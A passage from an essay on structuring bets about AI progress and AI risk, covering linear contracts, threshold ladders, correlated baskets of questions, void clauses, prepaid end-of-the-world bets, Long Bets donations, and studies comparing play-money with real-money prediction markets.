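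Ana and Ben are unusually far apart, and luck is harder to overcome when both forecasters are fairly good. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated one forecaster who always knew the true probabilities and another who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 independent questions, the worse forecaster won about 24% of the time. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated tournaments of 100 questions, in which a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points only 78% of the time. With 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best ones gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many weaker ones made errors that happened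 to improve their scores.

Aldous scored his contestants by squared error, and he calls counting correct predictions an extremely inefficient way to compare forecasters. Counting only wins in bets has the same problem, so a better bet would also consider how far each side's prediction was from the result.

### Paying by the point

A linear contract reduces the part that luck plays by paying a fixed sum for each unit by which a measured quantity ends above or below an agreed value. For example, Ben could pay Ana $10 for every ECI point above 186 at the deadline, and Ana could pay Ben $10 for every point below it. A score of 187.3 would then cost Ben $13, and a score of 178 would cost Ana $80. They could cap either side's payment at $160, which would apply at scores of 202 or above and 170 or below.

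Ana expects a score of 190 on average, four points above the line, which would be worth $40 to her without the cap. Because the score is more likely to pass 202 than to stay below 170 by her forecast, the cap takes a little away. Write g(z) for the average amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds z, counting zero whenever it doesn't. The cap at 202 is 1.5 standard deviations above her median and the one at 170 is 2.5 below it, so

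Ana's expected gain = 10 × (4 − 8 × g(1.5) + 8 × g(2.5)) = 10 × (4 − 0.234 + 0.016) = $37.82

The standard deviation of her payoff is $75. Ben's figures are the same, since his forecast is the mirror image of hers around 186.

An even-money bet on 186 gives her an expected gain of 0.383 times the stake, because she thinks she has a 69.1% chance of winning and a 30.9% chance of losing. To expect a gain of $37.82, she has to stake $99, which gives a standard deviation of $91. The linear contract has a standard deviation about 18% lower for the same expected gain.

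The saving grows when they repeat the bet. Over n independent bets, the expected total grows in proportion to n, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. The number of bets needed for the right forecaster's expected winnings to be two standard deviations above zero is

n = (2 × standard deviation ÷ expected gain)²

linear contract: (2 × 74.9 ÷ 37.8)² ≈ 16

yes-or-no bet: (2 × 91.2 ÷ 37.8)² ≈ 23

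By then the forecaster who is right has about a 98% chance of being ahead. This is a much stricter test than odds of 10:1 between two forecasts when the onlooker already assumes that one of them is correct.

With a single contract, Ana still wins something whenever the score is above 186, which by her forecast happens 69% of the time, so she is no more likely to come out ahead than before. The difference is the size of the payment. After a yes in the yes-or-no bet, an onlooker who gave the two forecasts equal weight should favour Ana's by 2.2 to 1, whether the score was 186.1 or 201. With the score itself, the odds are e^((score − 186)/8) to 1, which is 1.1 to 1 at 187 and 4.5 to 1 at 198. Each point is worth 0.18 bits of evidence and $10, so within the cap the money is exactly proportional to the evidence. The proportion is exact only because the two forecasts are bell curves of the same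 width, but it should hold roughly whenever two people disagree mainly about the middle of a range.

The linear contract also has a larger maximum loss than the yes-or-no bet, $160 instead of $99. By Ana's forecast, she has about a 4% chance of losing more than $99 and a 0.6% chance of losing the full $160. When she loses, she loses $51 on average, about half of what she would lose on the yes-or-no bet. Someone who can't afford to lose $160 can lower the rate per point or the cap.

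Epoch's revisions of old scores also matter less in the linear contract. The average shift of 1.1 points calculated earlier would change the payment by $11. In the yes-or-no bet, the same shift has about a 5% chance, by Ana's forecast, of reversing the result, which makes a difference of $198. The average error is around $10 in both cases, but friends are unlikely to fall out over an $11 change.

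A linear contract suits a disagreement about averages. If Ana and Ben both had a median forecast of 186, but Ana's standard deviation was 16 and Ben's was 8, neither would expect to gain from the contract, even though Ana would give a 16% chance to a score above 202 and Ben only 2%. They would do better with a yes-or-no bet on whether the score exceeds 202. The people who bet on explosive growth are probably in a similar position. If both sides expect growth of about 2% except for some chance of an explosion, a linear contract would nearly always pay almost nothing and occasionally pay a very large sum, much like the bet they made.

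### Ladders of thresholds

Ana and Ben can get most of the benefit of a linear contract by making several ordinary yes-or-no bets at different thresholds. For example, they could make three even-money bets of $35.50 each, with thresholds of 182, 186 and 190. If the score is 188, Ana wins two and loses one, so Ben pays her $35.50. Both should find each bet acceptable by itself, because Ben thinks even money is fair at 182, Ana thinks it is fair at 190, and both expect to gain at 186.

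With more thresholds, the ladder gets closer to the linear contract. Eight bets of $20 each, with thresholds four points apart from 172 to 200, give nearly the same payments. Both sides have to accept all eight together, because the outer bets are bad for one side on their own. Ben, for example, wouldn't normally bet at even money that the score will stay below 172.

| Format | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Largest loss | Bets needed for two standard deviations |
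|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet on 186, $99 | $38 | $91 | $99 | 23 |
| Three bets, $35.50 each | $38 | $80 | $106.50 | 18 |
| Eight bets, $20 each | $38 | $76 | $160 | 16 |
| Linear, $10 a point | $38 | $75 | $160 | 16 |

The three-bet ladder is probably the best choice for most friends. Its value in the last column is about two-thirds of the way from the single bet's to the linear contract's, and its largest loss is barely higher than the single bet's. It also needs no new kind of contract. Bettors who want separate odds at each threshold can apply the Even Odds rule to each, provided they fix the cap beforehand.

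Public bets on AI rarely seem to pay by degree, though. All the real bets described so far are all-or-nothing. In Marcus and Brundage's bet, Brundage owes the same $20,000 whether AI manages seven of the ten tasks or none. One likely reason is that many claims about AI don't include a number. Another is that people who bet in public usually want a winner, and a payment of $13 lets both sides say they were about right. But Brundage and Marcus could have agreed on a sum per task without changing their list.

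### Baskets of questions

When no single number covers the disagreement, two people can bet on several events. Accidents that affect one event, such as a faulty answer key, may then offset accidents that affect another. How much this helps depends on the payout rule. In Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, two of the seven milestones were enough to lose the whole stake, and when Barnett conceded, one reader suggested requiring three or four in any new bet. Seven smaller bets, each at its own odds, would have limited the damage further, because a bad benchmark would have cost only the stake placed on it.

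The events in a basket also have to be reasonably independent. If n bets have the same standard deviation s, and every pair has the correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

n s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The basket therefore gives as much protection against luck as a smaller number of independent bets:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 20 ÷ 6.7, or about three.

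| Questions | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The last row is 1/ρ, the limit that no basket can exceed. A two-standard-deviation verdict requires the equivalent of 16 independent contracts, so Ana and Ben would have to find questions with correlations below about 0.06. At a correlation of 0.3, no number of questions would be enough.

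Questions about AI capabilities are likely to have correlations well above 0.06. A few companies build all the leading models, and each new model is run on most of the tests at once. A shortage of chips or money would slow progress on all of them, and a better training method would speed it up. The ECI relies on this correlation, since one score can summarise many benchmarks only if their scores tend to rise together. Judges can also add to the correlation. One panel will decide all ten of Marcus and Brundage's tasks, so Brundage may lose several at once if its members are strict.

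The two larger bets on the growth question are an extreme case. Andrew Ho has bet $100,000 against Samuel Albanie's $25,000, and another $100,000 against Tom Cohen's $25,000. Both bets depend on the same number, so having two opponents doesn't spread his risk, and he will either win $50,000 or lose $200,000.

Ana and Ben could reduce the correlation by betting on relative results, such as whether AI will improve faster at mathematics than at software engineering. The overall pace of progress would then mostly cancel out. But they disagree about the overall pace, so this bet would be less noisy but wouldn't address their disagreement. They might do better to bet on the rise in the index over each of several years, as long as an unusually fast year doesn't make the next one fast too. But this would take longer, and an acceleration like the one Epoch AI dates to April 2024 can last for years.

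Forecasting platforms have the same difficulty when they rank people. In 2024 Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the disease spread, many of the answers would be yes, and if it didn't, most would be no. Counting these as 15 independent questions would exaggerate what they showed about skill. It proposed giving correlated questions less weight in the scores. A question asked for the second time gets half the weight of a new one, and a third repeat gets a third. For a group of N logically related questions, such as a ladder of thresholds, each question gets the weight

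log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

Three such questions count as 1.5 in total, and six count as 2.4. Metaculus used its judgment to weight questions that are merely similar, and it conceded that reasonable people might choose different weights.

The formula gives Ana and Ben's ladders rather too much weight, counting the three-bet ladder as 1.5 questions and the eight-bet ladder as 2.8. By the evidence formula above, knowing how all three bets came out provides 0.58 bits, or 1.3 times as much evidence as the 186 question alone. Even knowing the exact score provides only 1.6 times as much. The weights are still much better than counting the eight bets as eight separate questions.

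They also changed the ranking of AI forecasting bots in the Metaculus tournament. One bot rose from 13th place to 6th when its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as one and a half questions instead of three. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took such large moves as a sign that the ranking was still noisy even with that many questions. This fits the estimate in *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, that it takes around 100 distinct questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

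Counting results before the deadline can also mislead people with a basket of long bets. A question like "will this happen by 2034?" can resolve early only as a yes. Metaculus gives the example of 100 such questions over ten years, each with a 20% chance of a yes. After one year about two have resolved, both as yes, so a forecaster who said 50% for everything is ahead of one who correctly said 20%. The correct forecaster takes the lead only when the remaining questions resolve as no at the deadline. In a basket of AI milestones, the person who expects fast progress has this advantage until the deadline.

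### Removing irrelevant risks

A bettor can lose because of an event that neither side was trying to predict. The terms can sometimes exclude such events, by measuring the outcome differently or by calling off the bet if they happen.

Changing how the outcome is measured usually has fewer drawbacks. The parties to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* were worried about recessions, because if output per person fell by 14% and fully recovered within a year, the recovery would count as 16% growth with no help from AI. They therefore compare each quarter with the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so a recovery alone can't win the bet. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the official statisticians' third estimate for that quarter. The stakes also rise with consumer prices, so seven years of inflation won't change their real value. None of these rules can leave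 the bet without a winner.

Similarly, Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that need a robot, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. The drawback is that their bet does not test physical work, which many people would count as part of general intelligence.

A void clause cancels the bet in certain circumstances. For a bet on AI progress, an obvious one is a coordinated slowdown, in which the leading companies agree to hold back or governments make them. Suppose Ana and Ben both give this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, and both think the top ECI score would then certainly stay below 186. If they agree that a slowdown voids the bet, Ana's probability that she wins, provided the bet isn't cancelled, rises from 69% to 77%, and Ben's probability that she wins rises from 31% to 34%. The gap widens from 38 points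 to 43, and the expected evidence rises from 0.45 bits to about 0.5, even after allowing for the 10% chance that the bet is cancelled.

However, the clause favors Ana at the old odds, because she would have lost in every case it cancels. The midpoint between 77% and 34% is just under 56%, so she should now put up about $5 for every $4 from Ben. People who add a void clause late in the negotiation can easily forget to adjust the odds.

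A clause that voids the bet if the companies slow down can also remove part of the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose Ben expects slow progress partly because he gives a slowdown a 30% chance, while Ana gives it 10%. Ben then gives Ana a 44% chance of winning if the bet stands. The gap between their probabilities narrows to 33 points, and if the companies do slow down, Ben gets no credit for foreseeing it. The clause makes sense only if both sides consider a slowdown irrelevant and give it about the same probability.

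The wording of a void clause can add its own risk. One person who wanted to bet on progress by 2030 asked for a clause that would void the bet if the major companies made "deliberate or coordinated" slowdowns. Another reader asked whether one had already happened, since OpenAI had spent months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and the person who proposed the clause wasn't sure. A bettor who is about to lose has an incentive to call such an episode a slowdown, so the clause needs a test as exact as the one for winning.

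A general market crash raises the same problem for Remmelt. While he was looking for an opponent, one reader suggested voiding the bet if AI companies and the wider market crashed together, because that would not be evidence about AI in particular. Remmelt replied that a wider crash could both cause and result from trouble at AI companies, so the two would be hard to separate. He also didn't much mind why a crash happened, because he wanted to act while the companies were weak. His answer is right for a hedge, but the void clause would have been useful to someone trying to show that AI companies have a bad business model.

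His eventual opponent, a trader named Marcus (not Gary Marcus), wanted to keep out the effects of interest rates, tariffs and the broad market. They left out a void clause and looked for measures that these would affect less. Remmelt had first proposed measures of investment in AI, but the trader pointed out that a company could trigger one of them just by raising a small extra round of funding. They settled on revenue, and defined a crash as any two of these three events:

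- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

These numbers are much less sensitive to market sentiment, but they don't measure much of what Remmelt predicted. He thought a crash would most plausibly come from a fall in investment, while customers might mostly keep paying for their subscriptions. A reader of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* asked how such a crash could meet the bet's criteria, and Remmelt agreed that they reflected his view only indirectly. He later lowered his estimate of his chance of winning from a quarter to about one in eight, below the 17% that the odds imply. The trader gave him about a 4% chance, mostly because of possible accidents such as fraud or internal turmoil at one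 of the companies, which neither of them was trying to predict.

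## Staking money, play money or a donation

Remmelt's hedge against an AI market crash would be no use to him if the stakes were points, and a $50 bet wouldn't pay for the organisers he wants to fund. At his revised estimate of one chance in eight, he loses money on average:

0.125 × $25,000 − 0.875 × $5,000 = −$1,250

But people often pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, and he breaks even if a dollar after a crash is worth 1.4 times as much to him as a dollar without one. Few people can stake $25,000, and one reader of his offer said they didn't have that much to bet. The bet ends in less than three months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all have revenues far above the levels that would count as a crash, so he will almost certainly have to pay his $5,000.

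Most people who bet on AI stake money for a different reason, to make both sides take the question seriously. Gwern's essay *Prediction Markets* quotes Kant on a man who states his opinion with complete confidence and would happily bet one ducat on it. When someone asks him to bet ten, he notices that he could be wrong, though he may also dislike the risk. Large stakes impress onlookers too. Tabarrok, who called bets a tax on bullshit, wrote about the $300,000 growth bet in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He would side with Moll but didn't think either side was bullshitting.

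Locking up money for a bet costs more when the stakes are large and the wait is long. If Andrew Ho had to hand over his $200,000 for the growth bet at the start, and shares returned 5% a year above inflation, he would give up nearly $87,000 in returns by the end of 2033, which is more than the $50,000 he could win. Both sides can avoid this by keeping their money until the end, but then each has to trust the other to pay.

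Lock-up also affects prices on betting markets. A trader who is certain that something will happen in five years, and who can earn 5% a year elsewhere, should pay only about 78 cents for a contract that will pay a dollar then. So a price of 78% on an AI milestone five years away might come from traders who are sure it will happen. Page and Clemen (2013) studied markets that lasted more than a month and found that the time value of money affects whether traders can exploit the systematic bias in prices.

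Real-money bets can also break the law. Depending on its subject, a market may fall under gambling, securities or futures rules, as Gruca, Berg and Cipriano point out in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, and different countries' rules often conflict. They give the example of BETonSports, a British company that pleaded guilty to breaking American gambling laws. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue two friends who bet $100, but a court may refuse to make the loser pay.

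### When the winner is dead or already rich

An ordinary bet can't work between someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who doesn't, because the pessimist won't be alive to collect if they're right. Someone who predicts that AI will make everyone several times richer has a milder version of this problem, because a few thousand dollars won't mean much to them if they win.

Bryan Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky involves both problems. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices.

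These odds imply a probability of one in six, but only if a dollar is worth the same to Karnofsky whatever happens. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to him whenever his income doubles, and his income follows world output. If he expects to win only through the boom, each dollar he wins is worth a quarter as much to him, and he needs a 44% chance of winning to break even. If he expects to win only through the collapse, each dollar is worth twice as much and he needs only a 9% chance. We can therefore infer rather little about his probability from his acceptance of the bet. The bet does separate the verdict from the money if Caplan or Karnofsky dies before it is settled, since nobody pays but a backup judge still names the winner.

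### Paying the pessimist first

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays at the start. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes how Bryan Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

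A prepaid bet is partly a forecast and partly a loan. Suppose the pessimist receives one dollar now and will owe R dollars after t years, and that money earns a yearly return of r above inflation. The pessimist breaks even if the probability of doom is

d = 1 − (1 + r)^t ÷ R

For Caplan and Yudkowsky, R is 2 and t is 13. The break-even probability is 50% if r is zero, 35% if r is 2%, and zero if r is 5.5%. At 5.5%, Caplan could have doubled his money without betting, so he regards this as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level.

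Greg Colbourn was the next person to accept Caplan's terms, in 2026. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan has paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Because the wait is now less than four years, Caplan will earn at least 19% a year if he wins and Colbourn pays.

Colbourn had made a much larger bet of this kind in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to prefer animal welfare to AI safety. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, he has to send €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*).

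Grilo considered extinction very unlikely, so his main risk was that Colbourn wouldn't pay. At 5% a year above inflation, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by the repayment date. To break even, he needed to receive 60% of the €20,000 on average, and he expected to receive 90%. Colbourn thought humanity had about an even chance of surviving, so for him receiving €10,000 for sure roughly balanced a 50% chance of owing €20,000. Grilo added that Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after the deadline, so Colbourn probably expected to lose slightly.

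Prepayment puts all the risk of default on the optimist, who has to collect from someone who thought the debt might never fall due. Colbourn looked for ways to guarantee payment. He could pledge his house, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He could put the money in escrow with a third party both sides trusted, but then he couldn't use it. A contract secured by cryptocurrency would need collateral worth far more than the debt, in case prices crashed.

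These guarantees also defeat the purpose of the prepayment. If Colbourn has to set aside €20,000 to guarantee the debt, he could give €10,000 of it to PauseAI and not bet. Yudkowsky made much the same objection to him. The prepayment helps the pessimist only if the pessimist is free to spend it, and then the optimist has only a promise of repayment. Colbourn said he valued his reputation more than the sums involved, and Grilo believed him.

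### The cheaper loan

Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the commenters, argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet even given his own beliefs. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. If the world ended first, he would owe nothing under either the loan or the bet, so only the interest rate matters, however likely he thinks doom is. The bet costs him about 21% a year above inflation if he survives, so a cheaper loan would be better. Caplan uses similar reasoning against pessimists in general. He thinks they would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years if they took their own forecasts seriously, but he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

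Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose his collateral. Grilo thought someone in Colbourn's position should borrow from banks until further loans became as expensive as the bet, and then use both. This seems right. It means a prepaid bet makes financial sense only for people who have run out of ordinary credit, and they are also the least likely to be able to repay the optimist.

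Colbourn bet mainly to show how worried he was. A loan would have gone unnoticed, while the bet started a long discussion and brought several offers of further bets. He thought a small sum would have had less effect, because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already bet $100. He was willing to bet up to $250,000, and would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger from AI altogether.

Another commenter thought that accepting bad odds for publicity was slightly harmful, because it makes bets a worse guide to what people believe. Colbourn disputed that the odds were bad for him, partly because he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. But the commenter's general point is a good one, because the bet is strong evidence that Colbourn is serious about AI risk but weak evidence about whether his probability of doom by 2028 is 30% or 60%.

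Bettors can make a prepaid bet easier to interpret by separating the interest from the odds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested a bet in which Grilo would send him $50,000 immediately. If AI could not do the 2025 job of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031, Greenblatt would send back $75,000, a rounded figure based on

$50,000 × (1 + 1/5) × 1.045^5.5

The fifth is the actual bet, and it implies a one-in-six chance that AI will be able to do the job. The last factor is interest at 4.5% a year for five and a half years. Grilo wanted a higher rate because he expected shares to return perhaps 10% a year. At 10%, the repayment would be about $101,000, which is about $25,000 more than at 4.5%, on a bet in which Greenblatt risked only $10,000 before interest.

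Grilo declined because $50,000 was a large part of his savings. He also agreed with Greenblatt that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031, and doubted only that this would cause explosive economic growth. He later bet the forecaster David Manheim $2,000 that unemployment in the United States would be below 8% in 2027. That bet doesn't need a prepayment, because a person can take either side without expecting the end of the world.

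### Which futures leave money valuable

In 2026 a critic of prepaid bets suggested that pessimists should bet on the passage of policies that would improve the odds of survival, such as an American moratorium on data centres before 2030. If the moratorium passes, the pessimist expects to live long enough to use the winnings. If it doesn't, the pessimist loses money they were less likely to live to spend.

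This can change the acceptable odds a great deal. Suppose someone gives the moratorium a 10% chance, and thinks they have an 80% chance of surviving if it passes and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If they care only about money that they live to spend, the most they should pay for a contract worth one dollar if the moratorium passes is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 23 cents

They could buy at 20 cents, twice their own probability, and still be pleased with the bet.

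Readers pointed out that the value of winning a bet depends on what the money is for. Someone who wants to spend it on preventing a disaster may need it most if useful policies have only just passed or only just failed. The money would do little good if the danger was over or nothing could be done, so it is hard to know which side of the bet such a person should take. Money could also lose its value after a success, because a pause might give researchers time to make AI safe, and safe AI might make nearly everything cheap. A $100 bet that a moratorium will pass also gives whoever takes the other side a $100 incentive to stop it.

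The proposal still suits someone who wants money for their own use and has a clear idea of when they would need it. But other people can't infer that person's probability from the odds they accept, and they can infer even less about how likely that person thinks doom is.

### Settling a long bet in stages

People who expect to be alive and solvent may still not want to wait decades for a result. In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Tamay Besiroglu, who made the seven-milestone offer with Barnett, described a way to settle long bets early. Ana and Ben could use it for their larger disagreement, which is about whether AI will do most AI research by the end of 2030. Ana gives this a 60% chance and Ben gives it 20%.

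1. They bet on the claim at 40%, the midpoint, with a pot of $100. Ana puts in $40 and Ben puts in $60.
2. After an agreed time, each privately tells their friend Clara their current probability, and she announces both figures at once. Besiroglu suggested waiting five years, but Ana and Ben choose two.
3. Either of them can now end the bet, and the average of the two new figures then stands in for the result. If Ana says 70% and Ben says 40%, the average is 55%. This is 15 points above the original price, so Ben pays Ana $15.
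4. Each has to accept a further bet at the figure they have just given, on whichever side the other person leaves them.
5. If nobody ends the original bet, they repeat the procedure after another two years, until they settle or the claim resolves.

The further bets in step 4 are meant to discourage dishonest reports. Without them, Ana could say 90% instead of 70%, which would raise the average by ten points and bring her another $10. The bets let Ben respond by making her pay 90 cents for each dollar of a contract that she thinks is worth 70 cents.

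Besiroglu wanted the further bets to be fairly large. Each point Ana adds to her report raises the settlement by 50 cents. If the further bet has a pot of F dollars, the same point costs her F cents on average, so the pot has to be more than $50 to deter her from exaggerating. But above $50, she gains by understating her probability. She knows that Ben thinks the claim less likely than she does, so he will leave her the believer's side, which a lower figure makes cheaper. At exactly $50, she has no reason to prefer any figure between his probability and her own. The rule works better if neither person can guess which side the other will choose, but people who have argued about AI for years usually can guess.

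One reader doubted that two people who each think the other irrational would ever agree, and suggested they look for nearer-term questions. Another pointed out that money can change hands even if nobody learns anything. If Ana had got the original bet at 25% and neither of them changed their mind, the average would still be 40%, and Ben would owe her $15. Besiroglu replied that favourable odds are an advantage in any bet. Ana and Ben can avoid this problem by starting at the midpoint.

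The second reader also suggested betting on how the forecast on a market or a site such as Metaculus would change over a few years. This is probably the better method if enough people are forecasting a suitable question, because neither bettor can affect the settlement much by misreporting.

### Long Bets and donations

People willing to wait at least two years can register a bet with Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation has run since 2002 to encourage long-term thinking. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* (Gwern, 2017) reviews the site. Someone pays $50 to publish a prediction, which an opponent can challenge. Both put up the same amount, at least $200 each. The site invests the money and pays the stakes to the winner's chosen charity, which keeps the arrangement legal in the United States. The charity also gets half the investment growth, and the foundation keeps the other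 half.

That fee becomes expensive over time. If a donor puts $1,000 in a charitable fund that grows by 7% a year, the fund will hold $1,967 after ten years. If the donor bets the $1,000 instead and the pot grows at the same rate, a win sends the charity $2,967, made up of the $2,000 in stakes and $967 of the growth. The bet gives the donor's charity more on average than the fund only if the chance of winning is more than 1,967 ÷ 2,967, or 66%. In general, if one dollar would grow to g dollars, the break-even chance is g ÷ (1 + g).

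Gwern thought the site's cautious investments would earn much less than 7% and calculated the break-even chances for returns of 3% and zero. The table compares these chances with those for a 7% return.

| Length of bet | Pot grows 7% a year, charity gets half the growth | Charity gets 3% a year | Charity gets no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 53% | 54% | 57% |
| 5 years | 58% | 60% | 70% |
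| 10 years | 66% | 73% | 98% |
| 18 years | 77% | 99% | Not possible |

In these figures, money that goes to the opponent's charity counts as wasted. A donor who thinks well of that charity can accept a lower chance of winning.

The equal-stakes rule is probably a bigger obstacle. Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't have made their olympiad bet on the site, because both thought a gold medal unlikely, so neither would have backed it at even odds. Marcus and Brundage couldn't have bet there at ten to one. Ana and Ben would have to move their threshold from 190 to about 186 to bet there.

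By February 2017 Long Bets had registered only 29 bets in fifteen years, and about 96% of the money was in one of them, the investor Warren Buffett's bet that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat hedge funds. Even Buffett did not let the site hold the stakes, which went into a Treasury bond and later into shares of his own company. Gwern also reviewed predictions whose dates had passed and found that more than three times as many had proved false as true, although the predictors had supposedly been willing to bet on them at even odds. When Gwern offered to bet against open predictions, few if any of the predictors accepted. Gwern concluded that the foundation should close the site.

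Two people can avoid the fee and the equal stakes by agreeing privately that the loser will donate, as Marcus and Brundage did. Colbourn found donations simpler to arrange than personal payments. They may also make it easier to trust an opponent. Grilo was more confident of repayment because Colbourn had an altruistic reason for betting. A donor has less reason to fear risk, since a large charity can use a second €10,000 about as well as the first.

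The choice of charity matters. If Ana and Ben support the same food bank and the loser has to give it $100, the loser may count this toward what they would have given that year anyway. The bet costs the loser more if the money goes to a cause that only the winner supports, but some people would find this unpleasant enough to refuse the bet.

### Forecasting for play money

Play money removes the legal problems and most of the risk of default, so it would be the obvious choice if it worked as well as real money. Economists have often assumed that it doesn't, because people who risk nothing have little reason to do research or be honest. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) tested this on American football in *Prediction Markets*. Over 14 weeks in 2003, they recorded prices for 208 games on TradeSports, where people bet real money, and NewsFutures, where they bet points. For each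 game, they used the last trade before noon on game day, before the result was known.

They also entered both sets of prices in a contest with 1,947 human forecasters. Contestants gave a probability for each game, and the organisers scored these forecasts with a version of the Brier score. The average of the contestants' forecasts served as a scored poll to compare with the two markets.

| | Average of contestants | Real money | Play money |
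|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.476 | 0.468 | 0.467 |
| Rank after 14 weeks | 39th | 12th | 11th |

The gap of 0.003 between the two markets' absolute errors has a standard error of 0.016, so it could easily be chance. Their prices differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, so they weren't just copies of each other. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may cancel out. Real money gives people a better reason to look for information, but it also lets a rich trader move the price without knowing much. On a play-money site, traders can become rich only by forecasting well.

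The study is a limited test of whether money matters. NewsFutures let its richest players bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars, so its points had some value. Servan-Schreiber was also the chief executive of NewsFutures. Football fans already have plenty of information and published betting odds, which makes football easy to forecast even for people with no money at stake.

Rosenbloom and Notz looked at a wider range of events in 2006, and Gruca and colleagues summarise their results. The real-money market was significantly more accurate on whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day, and on a small set of other events including tennis, golf and politics. The two markets did not differ significantly on American team sports. Rosenbloom and Notz thought that traders in both markets could copy bookmakers' odds on team sports, but that on other subjects well-informed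 people would choose the market where they could earn money. They also suggested that bad forecasters in real-money markets eventually run out of funds and leave, while play-money sites keep them.

Gruca and colleagues compared forecasts of box-office takings for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. The average error was about 31% on the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange and about 41% on the real-money Iowa Electronic Markets, but with so few films the difference was not significant. The real-money traders also had little at stake. In nine of the markets, they were all business students who had received $5 or $10 to trade with as part of their coursework. A second test covered more than 500 films on the Hollywood exchange from 1999 to 2002. If wealth was steadily passing to the best forecasters, the exchange's forecasts should have become more accurate over that period, but they didn't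 improve significantly.

Recent evidence in favour of play money comes mostly from people connected with play-money markets. Hypermind (2026), which runs such markets, reports that it is essentially as accurate as the large real-money sites Polymarket and Kalshi when it scores all three the same way. A column in Jewish World Review by a writer connected with Hypermind claims that its forecasts were 16% better than those of the real-money site PredictIt and 17% better than Betfair's. That comparison covers only four votes, so one surprising result could have changed it considerably.

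Rosenbloom and Notz's results are probably the most relevant to questions about AI. Bookmakers don't publish odds on most AI benchmarks, so forecasters have to do their own research, and money may give them a reason to do it. But none of these studies shows a large effect of money on accuracy. The advantage of markets over polls may also be small. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues) points out that researchers have paid less attention to the size of that advantage than to whether it exists. In the football contest, the average forecast of people who had bet nothing was less than 0.01 worse than either market's on both measures of error.

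Studies of markets also don't establish how two people will bet against each other. A market can be accurate even if many of its traders are careless, because others can profit by correcting them. Ana and Ben have nobody to correct them, so their carelessness affects the result directly. NewsFutures gave more points to players who ran low, so someone could lose everything on a foolish bet and start again. Two friends who bet points can be just as careless unless they also care about their record.

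Play money doesn't remove lock-up either. A player who puts 500 points on a question about 2035 can't use them next month, so the best forecasters may avoid long-term questions. Manifold has tried to solve this by lending players points without interest. Two friends who keep score in a notebook don't have this problem, because they can write down any number of points.

Points still provide a ranking and a dated record of who predicted what. Gwern ignored play-money markets despite their similar accuracy because he thought a successful bettor should get a real reward, such as a steak dinner. Over several years of real-money trading, he turned $20 into $38. At stakes this small, people bet mostly for enjoyment and the record, and points can provide both.

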